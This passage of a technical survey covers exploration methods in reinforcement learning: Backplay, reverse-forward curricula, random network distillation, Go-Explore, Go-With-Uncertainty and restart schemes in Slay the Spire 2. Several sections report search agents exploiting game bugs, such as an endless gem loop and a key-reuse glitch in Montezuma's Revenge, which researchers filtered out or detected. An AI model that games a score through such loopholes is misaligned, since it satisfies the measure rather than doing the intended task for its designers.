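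If M is 40 and α is one half, these formulas give about 42 million, 128,000 and 3,200. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the huge differences between the results are meaningful. The analysis also assumes that a state's value depends only on its distance from the goal. It covers the time needed to estimate values for a fixed policy, not to find a better one.

The method can also slow learning. Suppose a maze has a shortcut near the ordinary start, but the recorded player takes a long detour. An agent that always begins at the ordinary start has many chances to find the shortcut, while a Backplay agent spends most of its early training on the detour. Resnick and colleagues expect ordinary training to do at least as well as Backplay in such a maze, though they didn't test this.

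They also expect little benefit from a single recording when the starting position varies a lot. In their example, an agent in a tree-shaped maze begins at the tip of a random branch and has to reach the trunk. One recording covers one route, and it doesn't help the agent in the half of the maze on the other side of the trunk.

### From a few recordings to any start

Robots often face this problem because the objects they handle are rarely in the same place twice. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency* (Tao, Shukla and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two-stage method that *FlashRFCL* builds on. The reverse stage starts the agent near the end of each recording and gradually moves the starting point back. The forward stage then trains the agent from other starting positions.

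In the reverse stage, each recording has its own marker, which moves back four or eight steps once the agent, starting from it, has succeeded three times in a row. Tao and colleagues tested this on robot-arm tasks with five recordings. The agent needed about 241,000 moves to succeed almost every time from the beginnings of the recordings. With one shared schedule for all five, it needed 415,000. With random starts along the recordings, it still hadn't reached that success rate after a million, so the order of the starting points mattered in these tasks too.

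For the forward stage, the program draws 1,000 ordinary starting positions and adds those from the recordings. It most often picks positions where the agent has succeeded in some, but fewer than 75 percent, of its last five attempts. Positions where the agent always fails come next, and those it has mastered come last. The program also returns to positions it hasn't used for a while. At first, the useful positions tend to resemble the recorded ones, and the range widens as the agent improves.

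The agent could forget what it learned in the reverse stage when the starting states change. To prevent this, Tao and colleagues keep the experience from that stage and draw half of the training data from it. They can do this because their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, unlike PPO, can learn from old experience.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on 21 simulated robot tasks that gave a reward only for success. With five recordings per task, it was the only method that had some success on every task. The forward stage helped most when recordings were scarce. It improved results over choosing ordinary starts at random with one recording for picking up a cube, up to five for stacking cubes, and up to ten for inserting a peg into a hole.

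The choice of recordings also mattered. Tao and colleagues trained 30 agents on the peg task, each with a different set of five recordings, and 29 reached a success rate above 80 percent within six million moves. They also trained five agents with the one set that had failed in their main experiment. Two learned the task, and the other three still had success rates close to zero after two million moves. When they trained five agents with another set, all five learned the task.

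The later version in *FlashRFCL* needs only one recording per task. It runs 1,024 copies of the simulator at once, and its average success rate over 14 tasks came close to 100 percent within an hour. In one task, a humanoid robot moves an apple into a bowl.

When there are several recordings, *FlashRFCL* begins the forward stage as soon as the agent has worked back to the start of one of them. In the earlier method, a single difficult recording could hold up all further training. *FlashRFCL* also chooses more starting positions close to the recorded ones. This made little difference with 1,024 copies of the simulator, but with only 16, agents that trained from evenly spread starts often had low success rates and never learned to stack cubes.

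The recording doesn't have to include the actions that produced it. Success rates fell only slightly without them, because the agent uses the recording mainly as a source of starting states. A person could therefore record a task using one type of robot control and train an agent that uses another.

When *FlashRFCL* used PPO as its learning algorithm, training failed completely. Salimans and Chen used PPO successfully with recordings, as did Resnick and colleagues, so the failure can't be a general limitation of PPO. The difference may come from how the algorithms use old experience, or from settings chosen to suit the other algorithm. The method also depends on resetting the simulator to recorded states, so a policy for a real robot has to learn in simulation before it can be tried on the robot.

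## Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall without recordings: returning to archived states

A recording supplies late starting states, but somebody has to play the game well enough to make one. Without a recording, the agent has to find those states itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, the main obstacle comes after the first reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even a random player leaves the first room once every few million steps. With enough practice, ordinary learners can average about 2,500 points, but they get stuck in the rooms after that.

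Pitfall, another Atari game, is harder. The player runs through 255 jungle rooms that contain only 32 rewards, and many actions reduce the score. An ordinary learner is penalized long before it finds any treasure, so it learns to stand still or pace near the start, as *Go-Explore* describes.

Researchers have tried two main remedies. One rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and the other stores states the agent has reached and starts later attempts from them.

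### Paying the agent for novelty

In a small game, a program can count how often the agent has visited each state and add an intrinsic reward of 1/√n on the nth visit, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting doesn't work directly on Atari screens, because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail and its count stays at one. The program needs a way to recognize screens similar to ones the agent has seen.

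Burda and colleagues do this with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent visits. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's squared error,

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f̂(x) is its prediction. The numbers mean nothing in themselves. But a network usually predicts better on inputs like those it has trained on, so the error is large for an unfamiliar screen and shrinks as the agent sees more like it. The agent trains with PPO on the sum of this reward and the game's own. The method's name is random network distillation.

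An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen can earn rewards forever from anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static. This is called the noisy-TV problem, and it also occurs in Montezuma's Revenge, where sticky actions make it unpredictable whether an agent at the edge of a room will cross into the next one. Burda and colleagues' agent with next-screen prediction ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while PPO with no intrinsic reward averaged 2,497. Random network distillation, whose prediction target depends only on the current screen and never changes for a given screen, averaged 8,152.

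Burda and colleagues also let the agent count novelty it would find in later games. Otherwise it would tend to avoid a dangerous jump towards an unexplored room, because death would cut off all future novelty. The agent still counts the game's own rewards only until it dies, because otherwise it could collect one easy reward, die on purpose and collect it again.

The score of 8,152 is higher than the human average of 4,753 that Burda and colleagues quote. With 1,024 copies of the game running at once, the agent's average score rose to 10,070, and one run of a smaller version visited all 24 rooms of the first level. On Pitfall, the agent scored −3.

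Novelty is a poor guide in some situations. Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and survive. The agent also failed to plan ahead. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and the last two doors block the way out, so the agent has to save two keys by passing two earlier doors that would earn it an immediate reward. The intrinsic reward for saving the keys wasn't large enough, and the agent only rarely did so by chance.

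Later methods did better, though not by much on Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57 trained 32 policies that gave different weights to novelty, and chose among them during training. It was the first agent to beat the human average on all 57 standard Atari games, but it took 78 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presents its successor, MEME, which needed 390 million. In the comparison in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), MEME scored 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge and 7,821 on Pitfall with sticky actions.

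BYOL-Hindsight returns to predicting the future but tries not to reward the agent for outcomes that depend on chance. In tests with three random seeds, reported in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), it found most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, while its predecessor stopped making progress almost at once when novelty was its only reward. Mhammedi and Cohan estimated its scores from a graph at roughly 14,500 on Montezuma's Revenge and 16,200 on Pitfall.

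### Two ways to lose a discovery

The inventors of Go-Explore blamed the limits of intrinsic reward on two failures, which they named detachment and derailment.

In their example of detachment, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It happens to enter the western maze first and explores half of it, using up the novelty reward along the way. A few random moves then take it into the eastern maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze completely. The far half of the western maze would still earn plenty of reward, but the path there no longer earns any, so the agent has no reason to go back. By now the network has probably also forgotten how to follow that path.

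Derailment happens when an agent tries to return to a place it wants to explore from, but random moves take it off the route. Agents usually explore by mixing random moves into their normal play, and they do this on the way back too. Salimans and Chen's agent showed that a few random moves can spoil a long route. With less randomness, an agent would get there more often but explore less once it arrived.

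Go-Explore deals with detachment by storing every interesting state the agent reaches. It deals with derailment by first returning to a stored state without random moves and then exploring from there.

### The archive

A complete archive of Atari states would be far too large, so Go-Explore groups similar states into cells and keeps one state per cell. In the simplest version, it shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel image with eight shades of grey. Screens that produce the same image belong to the same cell.

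The search begins with only the opening state in the archive. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a cell at random, with a probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of exploration steps in which it has visited that cell. A cell with three visits is therefore five times as likely to be picked as one with ninety-nine.
2. It loads the saved state for that cell into the simulator.
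3. It takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time. The character therefore tends to keep going in one direction instead of jittering on the spot.
4. It works out the cell for every screen it sees on the way. If the cell is new, the program saves the state, the score and the list of actions that led there. If the cell is already in the archive, the program replaces the stored state when the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

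The search phase of *Go-Explore* uses no neural network. It produces action sequences that work only if the game repeats exactly, so a second phase uses them to train a policy. This phase gives the best sequences to the backward algorithm as recordings and trains with sticky actions switched on. Training from a single recording succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, while training from ten recordings from separate searches succeeded in all five attempts.

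The size of the tiny picture matters a great deal. If the cells are too fine, the archive fills up with trivial variations of the same scene. If they are too coarse, a new room may look like an old one. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, therefore had the program adjust the picture during the search. It tries different sizes and numbers of shades on a sample of recent screens, and scores each choice by

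H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1).

Here n is the number of cells the sample would fall into, T is the number the designer wants, and H measures how evenly the screens spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. If the sample fell into twice as many cells as intended, the score would be divided by √2.

With these automatic cells, the final policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall, both with sticky actions. The best earlier averages under the same conditions were 11,618 and 0. On Montezuma's Revenge, the policies scored much higher than the routes the search found, which averaged 24,758. Part of that gain comes from selection, because 24,758 is an average over all the searches, while each policy could follow the best of its ten recordings. Training also removed wasted moves.

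A robot task allows a closer comparison between Go-Explore and intrinsic reward. A simulated arm had to put an object on a target shelf and got a reward only for success. There were four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. When Ecoffet and colleagues added an intrinsic reward based on visits to the same cells that Go-Explore used, PPO still found none in two billion frames. Go-Explore's search found a solution for every shelf within 20 million frames, and 198 of the 200 training runs that followed produced a reliable policy.

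The agent with the intrinsic reward never learned to grasp the object reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. The test can't really establish that, because Go-Explore removes both derailment and detachment, and it doesn't have to train a network while it searches. The test does rule out the choice of cells as an explanation for the difference between the two methods.

### How much the designer's knowledge is worth

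Ecoffet and colleagues also tried defining cells by hand. For Pitfall, a cell was the room number and the character's rough position. For Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level and the keys the character was carrying. Small hand-written programs extracted this information from the screen. The final policy played from the screen alone, without this information.

The score rose to 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, about 40 times the score with automatic cells, and to 102,571 on Pitfall, about 15 times. The Montezuma score exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million, and many games ended only because they reached the standard time limit. Without that limit, one agent often scored more than 40 million points. On Pitfall, where the maximum score is 112,000, the search found all 255 rooms.

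Many rooms in Pitfall look almost the same, which is probably why the room number helped so much. With fixed-size cells, the 2019 version reached about 22 rooms without finding any reward. With finer cells, it reached 30 rooms before the computer ran out of memory. On Montezuma's Revenge, the designers also steered the search more directly. They gave cells one level below the highest level reached so far a tenth of the weight, and gave a bonus to cells with the most keys at their location. So the very high scores depend on people knowing what progress in these games looks like, much as Choe's 2048 agent depended on someone knowing where to place the large tiles.

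A search for high scores will also find bugs in the game. In *Go-Explore*, 57 of 100 searches with automatic cells finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of these, the best route used a bug that keeps the player in the treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Those routes had to be filtered out before training.

Go-Explore's reliance on a deterministic game can also lead it to keep the wrong route. Its inventors imagine an agent that must cross a busy highway, either by running through the traffic or by taking a longer route over a bridge. If the traffic moves the same way every time, the search will eventually find a way through it. That route is shorter, so the program keeps it and discards the bridge. But no policy can run through the traffic safely once it varies, so the second phase has nothing useful to learn from. Keeping many different routes would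 help if some of them used the bridge.

### A population instead of an archive

Mhammedi and Cohan, both at Google Research, dropped the cells. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty, runs many copies of the game at once, called particles, and repeatedly moves the unsuccessful ones to the point the best one has reached. For Atari, they used four groups of 32 particles.

In this example, which uses invented scores and novelty values, a group of three particles starts one round from the same saved state with 400 points.

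- Each particle picks a random action and mostly keeps to it for a short stretch, between 5 and 15 steps in Montezuma's Revenge. Particle 1 climbs a ladder and survives. Particle 2 walks off a ledge and loses a life, which counts as dying. Particle 3 moves to the left and survives.
- The program compares the survivors. Both still have 400 points, so it looks at the novelty of their screens, measured by random network distillation. Particle 1 has a novelty of 0.9 and particle 3 has 0.4, so particle 1 wins.
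- Particle 2 becomes a copy of particle 1. Particle 3 stays where it is and carries on.

If particle 3 had picked up a key worth 100 points, it would have won regardless of its novelty, because the program compares scores first. If all three had died, each would have gone back one to three saved states along its own path and tried again. After 10 to 20 rounds, the program moves the whole group to the current winner. It also moves any group whose best score is below the highest score found so far.

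The twenty-step chain shows why copying survivors is so effective. An agent choosing at random gets through the chain about once in a million episodes. With ten particles, about half pick the wrong action at each step and die, and copies of the survivors replace them. The probability that all ten die at the same step is only 1 in 1,024, so the group gets through all twenty steps 98 percent of the time, even without going back to earlier states. That takes 200 moves. Starting from the end and working backward took a similar number, but it requires the designer to know where the end is. The backward method does leave the agent with a policy, whereas the particles only find a route.

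On this chain, a mistake kills at once, so the deaths alone guide the search. Mhammedi and Cohan analyse a harder case, in which the wrong branch at each fork leads into a trap where two thirds of the following moves are fatal. Let x be the share of particles on the right path. At the next fork, half of them turn off into a trap but survive for now, while only a third of the particles already in traps survive. After copying, the share on the right path is

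3x / (2(1 + 2x)).

If x starts at 1, it falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and settles at 1/4. A quarter of the particles therefore stay on the right path no matter how long the path is, whereas a single random walker would have to guess right at every fork.

The result depends on the traps being deadly. If particles could survive in them, the share on the right path would halve at every fork. Much of Montezuma's Revenge is like that, because a character can walk around explored rooms for a long time without dying. The search then needs to use novelty to identify which survivors are making progress.

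Mhammedi and Cohan's tests support this. When they chose the winner at random among the survivors, the search never finished the first level. It did only slightly better when they kept the novelty measure but stopped moving whole groups to the winner. Dividing the 128 particles into two or four groups worked about equally well, while eight groups did worse and a single group did worst. Results varied much more when they fixed the lengths of the stretches and rounds for a whole run than when they drew them afresh each time. All of these tests were on Montezuma's Revenge, and most used eight runs per version.

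The method gives up some of Go-Explore's protection against detachment. An archive keeps a record of every cell, but 128 particles can be in at most 128 places, and regrouping abandons most of those. The method needs much less memory, though, because the program deletes any saved state that no current particle descends from. Losing these states apparently does little harm in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall, but it could do more in a game where the best early route leads to a distant dead end.

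### The scores and the conditions behind them

The table compares final policies from methods that don't use hand-defined cells. All the scores come from games with sticky actions.

| Method | Loads saved states in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | No | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME | No | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | No | about 14,500 | about 16,200 |
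| Go-Explore | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty | Yes | 196,312 | 101,972 |

(Mhammedi and Cohan give 6,945 for Go-Explore on Pitfall, which is the score its search reached before training.)

Go-With-Uncertainty scored more than four times as much as Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge and almost fifteen times as much on Pitfall. It nearly matched the version of Go-Explore with hand-defined cells on Pitfall but scored far below it on Montezuma's Revenge. Two methods in the table that don't load saved states also beat Go-Explore on Pitfall, so loading them doesn't guarantee a better result.

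Go-With-Uncertainty and Go-Explore both used saved states, but they searched under different conditions. Go-With-Uncertainty's search was harder in one respect, because it used sticky actions while Go-Explore searched a deterministic game. Other differences made it easier. Mhammedi and Cohan switched off Pitfall's twenty-minute timer during the search by writing to the console's memory, though the timer ran normally in training and testing. They also treated the loss of a single life as death, whereas Go-Explore searched until all lives were gone. In Pitfall, they treated any loss of points as death too. These rules kept the search from continuing from a damaged position.

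Mhammedi and Cohan also built a detector for a bug they had found in Montezuma's Revenge. If the character jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The first room's key comes back after a while, so a particle could repeat this forever. The detector compares part of the screen with stored pictures of that room and marks the particle as dead when it detects the bug. They describe their results as free of domain-specific knowledge, which is fair for the cells but not quite true of the whole system.

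The returning key also legitimately affects the highest scores. Some of the best policies walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key reappears, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms, so a higher score on this game doesn't always reflect wider exploration. Salimans and Chen's agent had already used this feature. It may also explain how a search that always puts the score first gets past the level's locked exit, since a key used too early can be collected again.

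Mhammedi and Cohan's search found routes that averaged 98,249 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 400 million frames, while Go-Explore's averaged 24,758 after 2 billion. On Pitfall, their routes averaged 54,440 points after 600 million frames. The search was clearly better, even allowing for the different rules. But Mhammedi and Cohan also changed the training. They split each recording into as many as ten segments that end at rewards, and trained on all the segments at once for 15 to 20 billion frames, compared with Go-Explore's 10 billion. Nobody has put Go-Explore's recordings through the newer training, so we can't tell from the final scores how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from the training.

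Training the policy took at least 25 times as many frames as a single search, which took 400 to 600 million. Each policy learned from ten recordings, each from a separate search, and training took about 2.5 to 5 times as many frames as all ten searches combined. Go-Explore, counted the same way, spent 20 billion frames on its searches and 10 billion on training. At least on these games, learning to play a route reliably now takes more frames than finding one.

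Mhammedi and Cohan found the same in robot tasks. When a simulated hand had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, the search typically found a solution within about 24,000 frames, while training typically took nearly 10 million. The final policies, which saw only camera images, succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of attempts at three such tasks, and in 96 percent of attempts at walking a four-legged robot through a maze. The search for the hand tasks had more guidance than the tasks' own rewards provide, because the hand got an extra reward for touching the right object and losing contact counted as death.

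### Walking back instead of loading

An agent can return to a stored state without a reset if it learns to get there by playing. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that does this with a policy that receives a target cell along with the screen. Distant targets proved too difficult, so the program sets the cells along the best known route as targets, one at a time. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches and 3 for the last one. It may skip up to nine cells ahead, so it doesn't have to copy the route exactly.

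When it arrives, it explores either with random actions or by sending the policy towards further cells, including neighbouring ones that aren't in the archive yet. Ecoffet and colleagues had the program choose between the two with equal probability, so their results can be compared directly. At first both methods found new cells at about the same rate, but by the end of training the policy had found about four times as many as random actions had. Once the policy has learned to climb a ladder, it can use that skill in every room instead of relying on chance each time.

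This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, with hand-defined cells. Those scores are high for a method without resets, but the version that loaded saved states scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge and 5 times as much on Pitfall. The version without resets was still improving when training stopped, so some of the gap may come from the amount of training. Ecoffet and colleagues report no results for it with automatic cells, so its scores can't fairly be compared with those of random network distillation or MEME.

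An agent that walks back to a stored cell has fewer steps left for exploring. *TopoExplore* (2026), which describes a recent variant of Go-Explore, calculates this loss for a game that sends the agent back to the start every T steps. If the cell is ℓ steps away, the agent has only T − ℓ steps left when it arrives, and it can never explore anything more than T steps from the start. On an open grid, that limits it to 2T² + 2T + 1 positions, or 20,201 if T is 100. An agent that loads the stored state instead has all T steps for exploring and can get further from the start each time.

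Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also have the agent walk, but their method, SIERL, chooses destinations on the edge of what the agent knows. If the agent has visited a state N times, the state's familiarity is N/(N + 1), so one visit gives 0.5 and nine visits give 0.9. The familiarity of a destination is the product of these values along the route to it, so a distant place counts as familiar only when the agent knows the entire route well. A route through ten states has a familiarity of 0.35 after nine visits to each state and 0.90 after 99 visits to each.

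SIERL rules out destinations that are more familiar than a chosen threshold. Among the rest, it favours those the agent has practised most and those on a short route from the start to the final goal, by its own distance estimates. The agent goes to the chosen destination and then heads for the goal. If it reaches a state it has almost never visited on the way, it may switch to the goal immediately.

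Sotirchos and colleagues tested SIERL only on small grid worlds, with ten random seeds. In narrow hallways, where the agent slips back unless it makes an exact series of moves, SIERL did about as well as an intrinsic reward for novelty. In a set of four connected rooms, the intrinsic reward did better at reaching the main goal, but SIERL beat every other method when the test picked a random target. SIERL also did best with random targets in a room with a large obstacle. When it chose destinations at random instead of ranking them, SIERL was notably worse at reaching the main goal in the four rooms.

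These results provide little evidence about Montezuma's Revenge. SIERL counts visits to individual states, which isn't possible with Atari screens, and the designer has to set the familiarity limit for each environment. Sotirchos and colleagues also didn't compare SIERL with Go-Explore, so it's unclear whether SIERL's way of choosing destinations is better than picking cells the agent has seldom visited.

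### Is it fair to load a saved state?

Someone playing on the original console can't load a saved state, so if they die in the tenth room, they have to go through the first nine again. After the announcement of Go-Explore, researchers argued over whether a method that loads saved states has solved the same problem as one that has to replay the route to them.

Its inventors replied that there are two kinds of problem. In one, the agent has to cope with chance only once it is deployed, and the designer may train it in any way that works. In the other, it has to learn in the real world, where nobody can undo a mistake. They pointed out that most robot learning is of the first kind, since it already takes place in simulators to save time and avoid damage. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two and claimed their results only for the first. Mhammedi and Cohan defend their own resets in much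 the same way. Their final policies never load a state, and they start at the beginning, receive only the screen as input and play with sticky actions, like the policies they are compared with.

This is a good defence of the final scores, because how the computer practised hardly matters if the question is whether it can learn to play Montezuma's Revenge well. It is a weaker defence of the claim that one exploration method is better than another. Random network distillation, MEME and BYOL-Hindsight had to play their way back to the frontier in every episode, and as the chain example shows, skipping that step can reduce a million episodes to a few hundred moves. Mhammedi and Cohan conclude that training a policy to seek novelty is an inefficient way to explore. Their results support that conclusion where resets are available, but don't show how the methods would compare without resets.

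A fairer test would let a novelty-seeking agent start its episodes from saved states too. If it then caught up, the resets would explain most of the difference. If it still lagged behind, that would be much better evidence that searching first and training afterwards is the stronger approach.

A search can also reach some states that a policy can't reach reliably. *Go-Explore* gives the example of poker, where no series of actions reliably gives a player two aces. A program can save a state in which the player holds them and practise from it, which may well be useful, but the saved state doesn't include a way to reach it. A search that keeps its most successful attempts will also tend to save the lucky ones. This problem is more serious in card games than in Atari games, where sticky actions add only a little luck.

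## Slay the Spire 2: restarting where runs are lost

Slay the Spire 2, which went on sale in March 2026, is a card game in which luck affects almost every decision. The player picks a character and climbs through three acts of randomly generated rooms, about fifty in all. Many rooms contain a fight, in which the player draws cards from a deck, spends limited energy to play them, and then takes the enemies' attacks. After most fights, the player may add a card to the deck. Damage carries over to the next fight, and the run ends when the player's hit points reach zero.

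*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) reports about 800 decisions in a run with a character called the Defect, 85 percent of them in fights. (This is a separate team from Chen and Xie.) The choices between fights are fewer, but they affect the rest of the run. The final bosses have so many hit points that the player needs a deck whose damage grows during the fight, and this is often different from the deck that does best early on. An agent can therefore win its early fights easily while building a deck that will lose the final fight.

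The game has difficulty levels called Ascensions, from 0 to 10, each adding a handicap. At Ascension 10, the player must beat two final bosses in a row. In Chen and Xie's early measurement, the last act's boss caused most of the losses even at Ascension 0, although the agent made few of its decisions there. So they started half of all training episodes from states the agent had already reached, mostly in the parts of the game where its complete runs were failing. The closest earlier scheme is carousel shaping in 2048, which starts episodes equally often from every stage.

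### Returning to a state by replaying it

Chen and Xie run the game's own program without its graphics. A ten-character code, the seed, determines the maps, enemies and shuffles, so the same seed and the same actions always produce the same run. They therefore save a state by storing only the seed and the actions that led there. To restart from it, they replay those actions and then let the agent take over.

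Before the agent continues from a restart, the program checks that the agent's observation matches a stored fingerprint. All 3,765 restarts in the final calibration run passed. The check covers only what the agent observes, so an error in a hidden part of the game might not show up until later.

Replaying takes simulator time, and the agent learns nothing from the repeated decisions. Restarting at the last boss means repeating nearly a whole run. The seed also fixes what comes next, including the order of the cards still to be drawn, so an agent that kept returning to one state could learn to beat one particular shuffle. Each copy of the game keeps only its 16 most recent states of each kind, which limits this risk.

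AlphaDefect avoids both problems by saving the player's deck, hit points and other possessions, then using them to set up the next fight with a new shuffle.

### The failure map

Chen and Xie divide the saved states into twelve situations, and the program chooses among them. Each act has four: the start of the act, and the first decision of a fight against ordinary monsters, an elite (a stronger enemy) or a boss.

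1. It records where runs from the ordinary start end in a loss. Restarted episodes don't count.
2. A loss in a fight adds 0.65 to that situation's total and 0.35 to the total for the start of the act, because the agent may have lost through the cards it chose since then. A loss outside a fight adds 1 to the start of the act.
3. After every ten rounds of training, the program halves the old totals and adds the new ones.
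4. It then restarts from situation s with probability

p(s) = (share of the total in s + 0.02) / 1.24.

The 0.02 keeps every situation in use, and dividing by 1.24 makes the twelve probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the first 100 losses consist of 40 to the first act's boss, 20 to elites in the second act and 40 to the last act's boss. The last boss then has a total of 26, or 26 percent, and the start of its act has 14. The program chooses the last boss for (0.26 + 0.02) / 1.24 = 22.6 percent of restarts and the start of the last act for 12.9 percent. Each of the six situations with no losses gets 1.6 percent. If the next 100 losses all come at the last boss, its share of restarts rises to 43.5 percent. (A copy of the game that has no saved state for a situation chooses among the others.)

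The program also has to pick one of the saved states within the situation. If the agent has restarted from a state n times and lost ℓ times, that state's weight is

w = 0.1 + 4q(1 − q), where q = (ℓ + 1) / (n + 2).

A state the agent has never restarted from has q = 0.5 and a weight of 1.1, as does a state with four losses in eight attempts. A state with eight losses in eight attempts has a weight of only 0.46. Florensa and colleagues preferred uncertain starts in their robot tasks for the same reason, but here the rule also reduces restarts from states the agent can't win. Many saved states come from runs that later failed, so even near the end of the game the agent may have a deck that can't win.

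### The stage with the most losses

Chen and Xie show with a small example that the failure map can send the agent to the wrong place. Suppose a run has two stages, and the agent passes the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. Out of 100 runs, it loses 40 in the first stage, loses 30 in the second and wins 30, so the map gives more weight to the first stage.

Now suppose practice can raise either success rate by ten percentage points. Improving the first stage raises the overall win rate to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent, while improving the second raises it to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. The second stage is therefore better to practise, even though fewer runs are lost there.

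The loss counts are misleading because every run plays the first stage but only 60 in 100 reach the second. At that rate, the agent would have to fail the second stage more than two thirds of the time for it to have more losses than the first. Dividing each stage's losses by its visits would give failure rates of 40 and 50 percent and correctly identify the second stage as the harder one for the agent, but Chen and Xie's map doesn't do this.

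The mistake loses only one point in this example. The example also assumes that equal practice brings equal improvement in both stages, which may not be true in a real game. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the map helps.

### Eighteen training runs

Chen and Xie compared three ways of training: ordinary starts only, restarts spread evenly over the twelve situations, and restarts that follow the failure map. They tested each method on two characters, the Regent and the Silent, at Ascension 0, with three random initialisations of the network for each combination of method and character. Each of the 18 agents learned from 50 million decisions and then played the same 1,024 complete games. The table shows how many they won.

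| Character and initialisation | Ordinary starts | Uniform restarts | Failure-driven restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regent 1 | 74 | 54 | 99 |
| Regent 2 | 60 | 54 | 94 |
| Regent 3 | 80 | 106 | 131 |
| **Regent average** | **6.97%** | **6.97%** | **10.55%** |
| Silent 1 | 114 | 72 | 86 |
| Silent 2 | 28 | 53 | 40 |
| Silent 3 | 29 | 35 | 46 |
| **Silent average** | **5.57%** | **5.21%** | **5.60%** |

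Uniform restarts brought no average gain for either character. For the Regent, they produced the same number of wins as ordinary starts, 214 in total, and did worse from two of the three initialisations. Extra practice in the later parts of the game was evidently not enough by itself to improve results.

Failure-driven restarts beat uniform restarts from all three Regent initialisations, by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. With only three comparisons, one method or the other would win all of them a quarter of the time even if the two were equally good. The differences are fairly similar in size, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but a 95 percent interval based on them still runs from about 1 to 6 points. For the Silent, results depended far more on the initialisation than on the method, which had no clear effect.

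Practising the last boss probably wasn't the main source of the Regent's gain, since that boss's share of restarts was only slightly higher under the failure map (8.5 percent) than under uniform restarts (7.2 percent). The larger shift was towards the starts of acts and the bosses of the first two acts, and away from ordinary and elite fights in the third. But the Silent's restarts shifted in much the same way without any clear benefit, so the shift doesn't explain why the method worked for only one character.

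Every agent learned from the same number of decisions, but the methods used different amounts of simulator time. Each method's six agents together learned from 300 million decisions, and the program replayed another 150 million for uniform restarts and 135 million for failure-driven ones. So the failure map didn't beat uniform restarts by using more simulation. Its advantage over ordinary starts is less certain, because agents using ordinary starts could have trained for longer in the same time. Recorded training time was 18 percent longer with the failure map, though Chen and Xie used a mixture of hardware.

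In an earlier pilot, Chen and Xie continued training one Regent agent for about two million decisions at a time. Failure-driven restarts beat uniform restarts by 6 and 4 points in two comparisons but lost by 3.5 points in another.

### Drilling the second final boss

At Ascension 10, an Ironclad agent reached the first final boss in 63 percent of its runs, beat it in 64 percent of those, and then beat the second boss in 32 percent of the remaining runs, for an overall win rate of 13 percent. As in the two-stage example, these rates multiply, so a five-point improvement against the second boss would add about two points to the overall rate, while the same improvement at either earlier step would add about one. The second boss therefore looks like the best place to practise.

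Chen and Xie restarted training episodes at the second boss for two agents, one playing the Ironclad and one the Regent. They varied the hit points left at the restart, played each practice fight four times, and gave the agent an extra reward for the result. For comparison, they trained the same two agents for equally long with the usual restarts. The Ironclad agent won 141 of 1,024 complete games after the boss practice and 138 after the usual training. The Regent agent won 102 after the boss practice and 138 after the usual training.

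The Regent's drop is too large to be explained by luck in the test games, although luck in a single training run may have contributed. The experiment changed the starts, the reward and the repetition together, so it can't show which of them caused the drop.

The decks may be part of the problem. Chen and Xie took 125 runs that had failed at the final bosses and replayed the whole last act twelve times from each. In 90 cases, none of the replays won. In 72 cases, replaying just the boss fights with the same shuffles didn't produce a win either. They conclude that the decks from the first two acts couldn't beat both bosses. If so, much of the drilling was on fights that couldn't be won. But a limited number of failed replays can't prove that a better player would also have lost.

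Better play in these fights wins some extra runs. When a tree-search program took over at the first final boss, it won 66 of 400 Ironclad runs and 72 of 400 Regent runs, compared with 51 and 61 for the agents alone. Chen and Xie then trained the network to copy the search's choices, which also made it worse. Starting from the same boss fights, the retrained agents won 60 Ironclad runs and 62 Regent runs, while the original agents won 74 with each character.

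### Longer training at the highest difficulty

The improvements that held up came from longer training at Ascension 10, where Chen and Xie trained three weaker agents for another 201 million decisions each. In 1,024 new games, the Defect's wins rose from 31 to 80 and the Silent's from 16 to 31. The Necrobinder's rose from 13 to 20, which could be chance. A second round of the same length did not clearly improve the Defect's results further.

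A separate continuation of 118 million decisions produced the released agents for the Ironclad, the Defect and the Silent. In 2,560 games per character, the Ironclad's win rate rose from 12.4 to 15.6 percent and the Defect's from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. The Silent's gain was again too small to be sure of.

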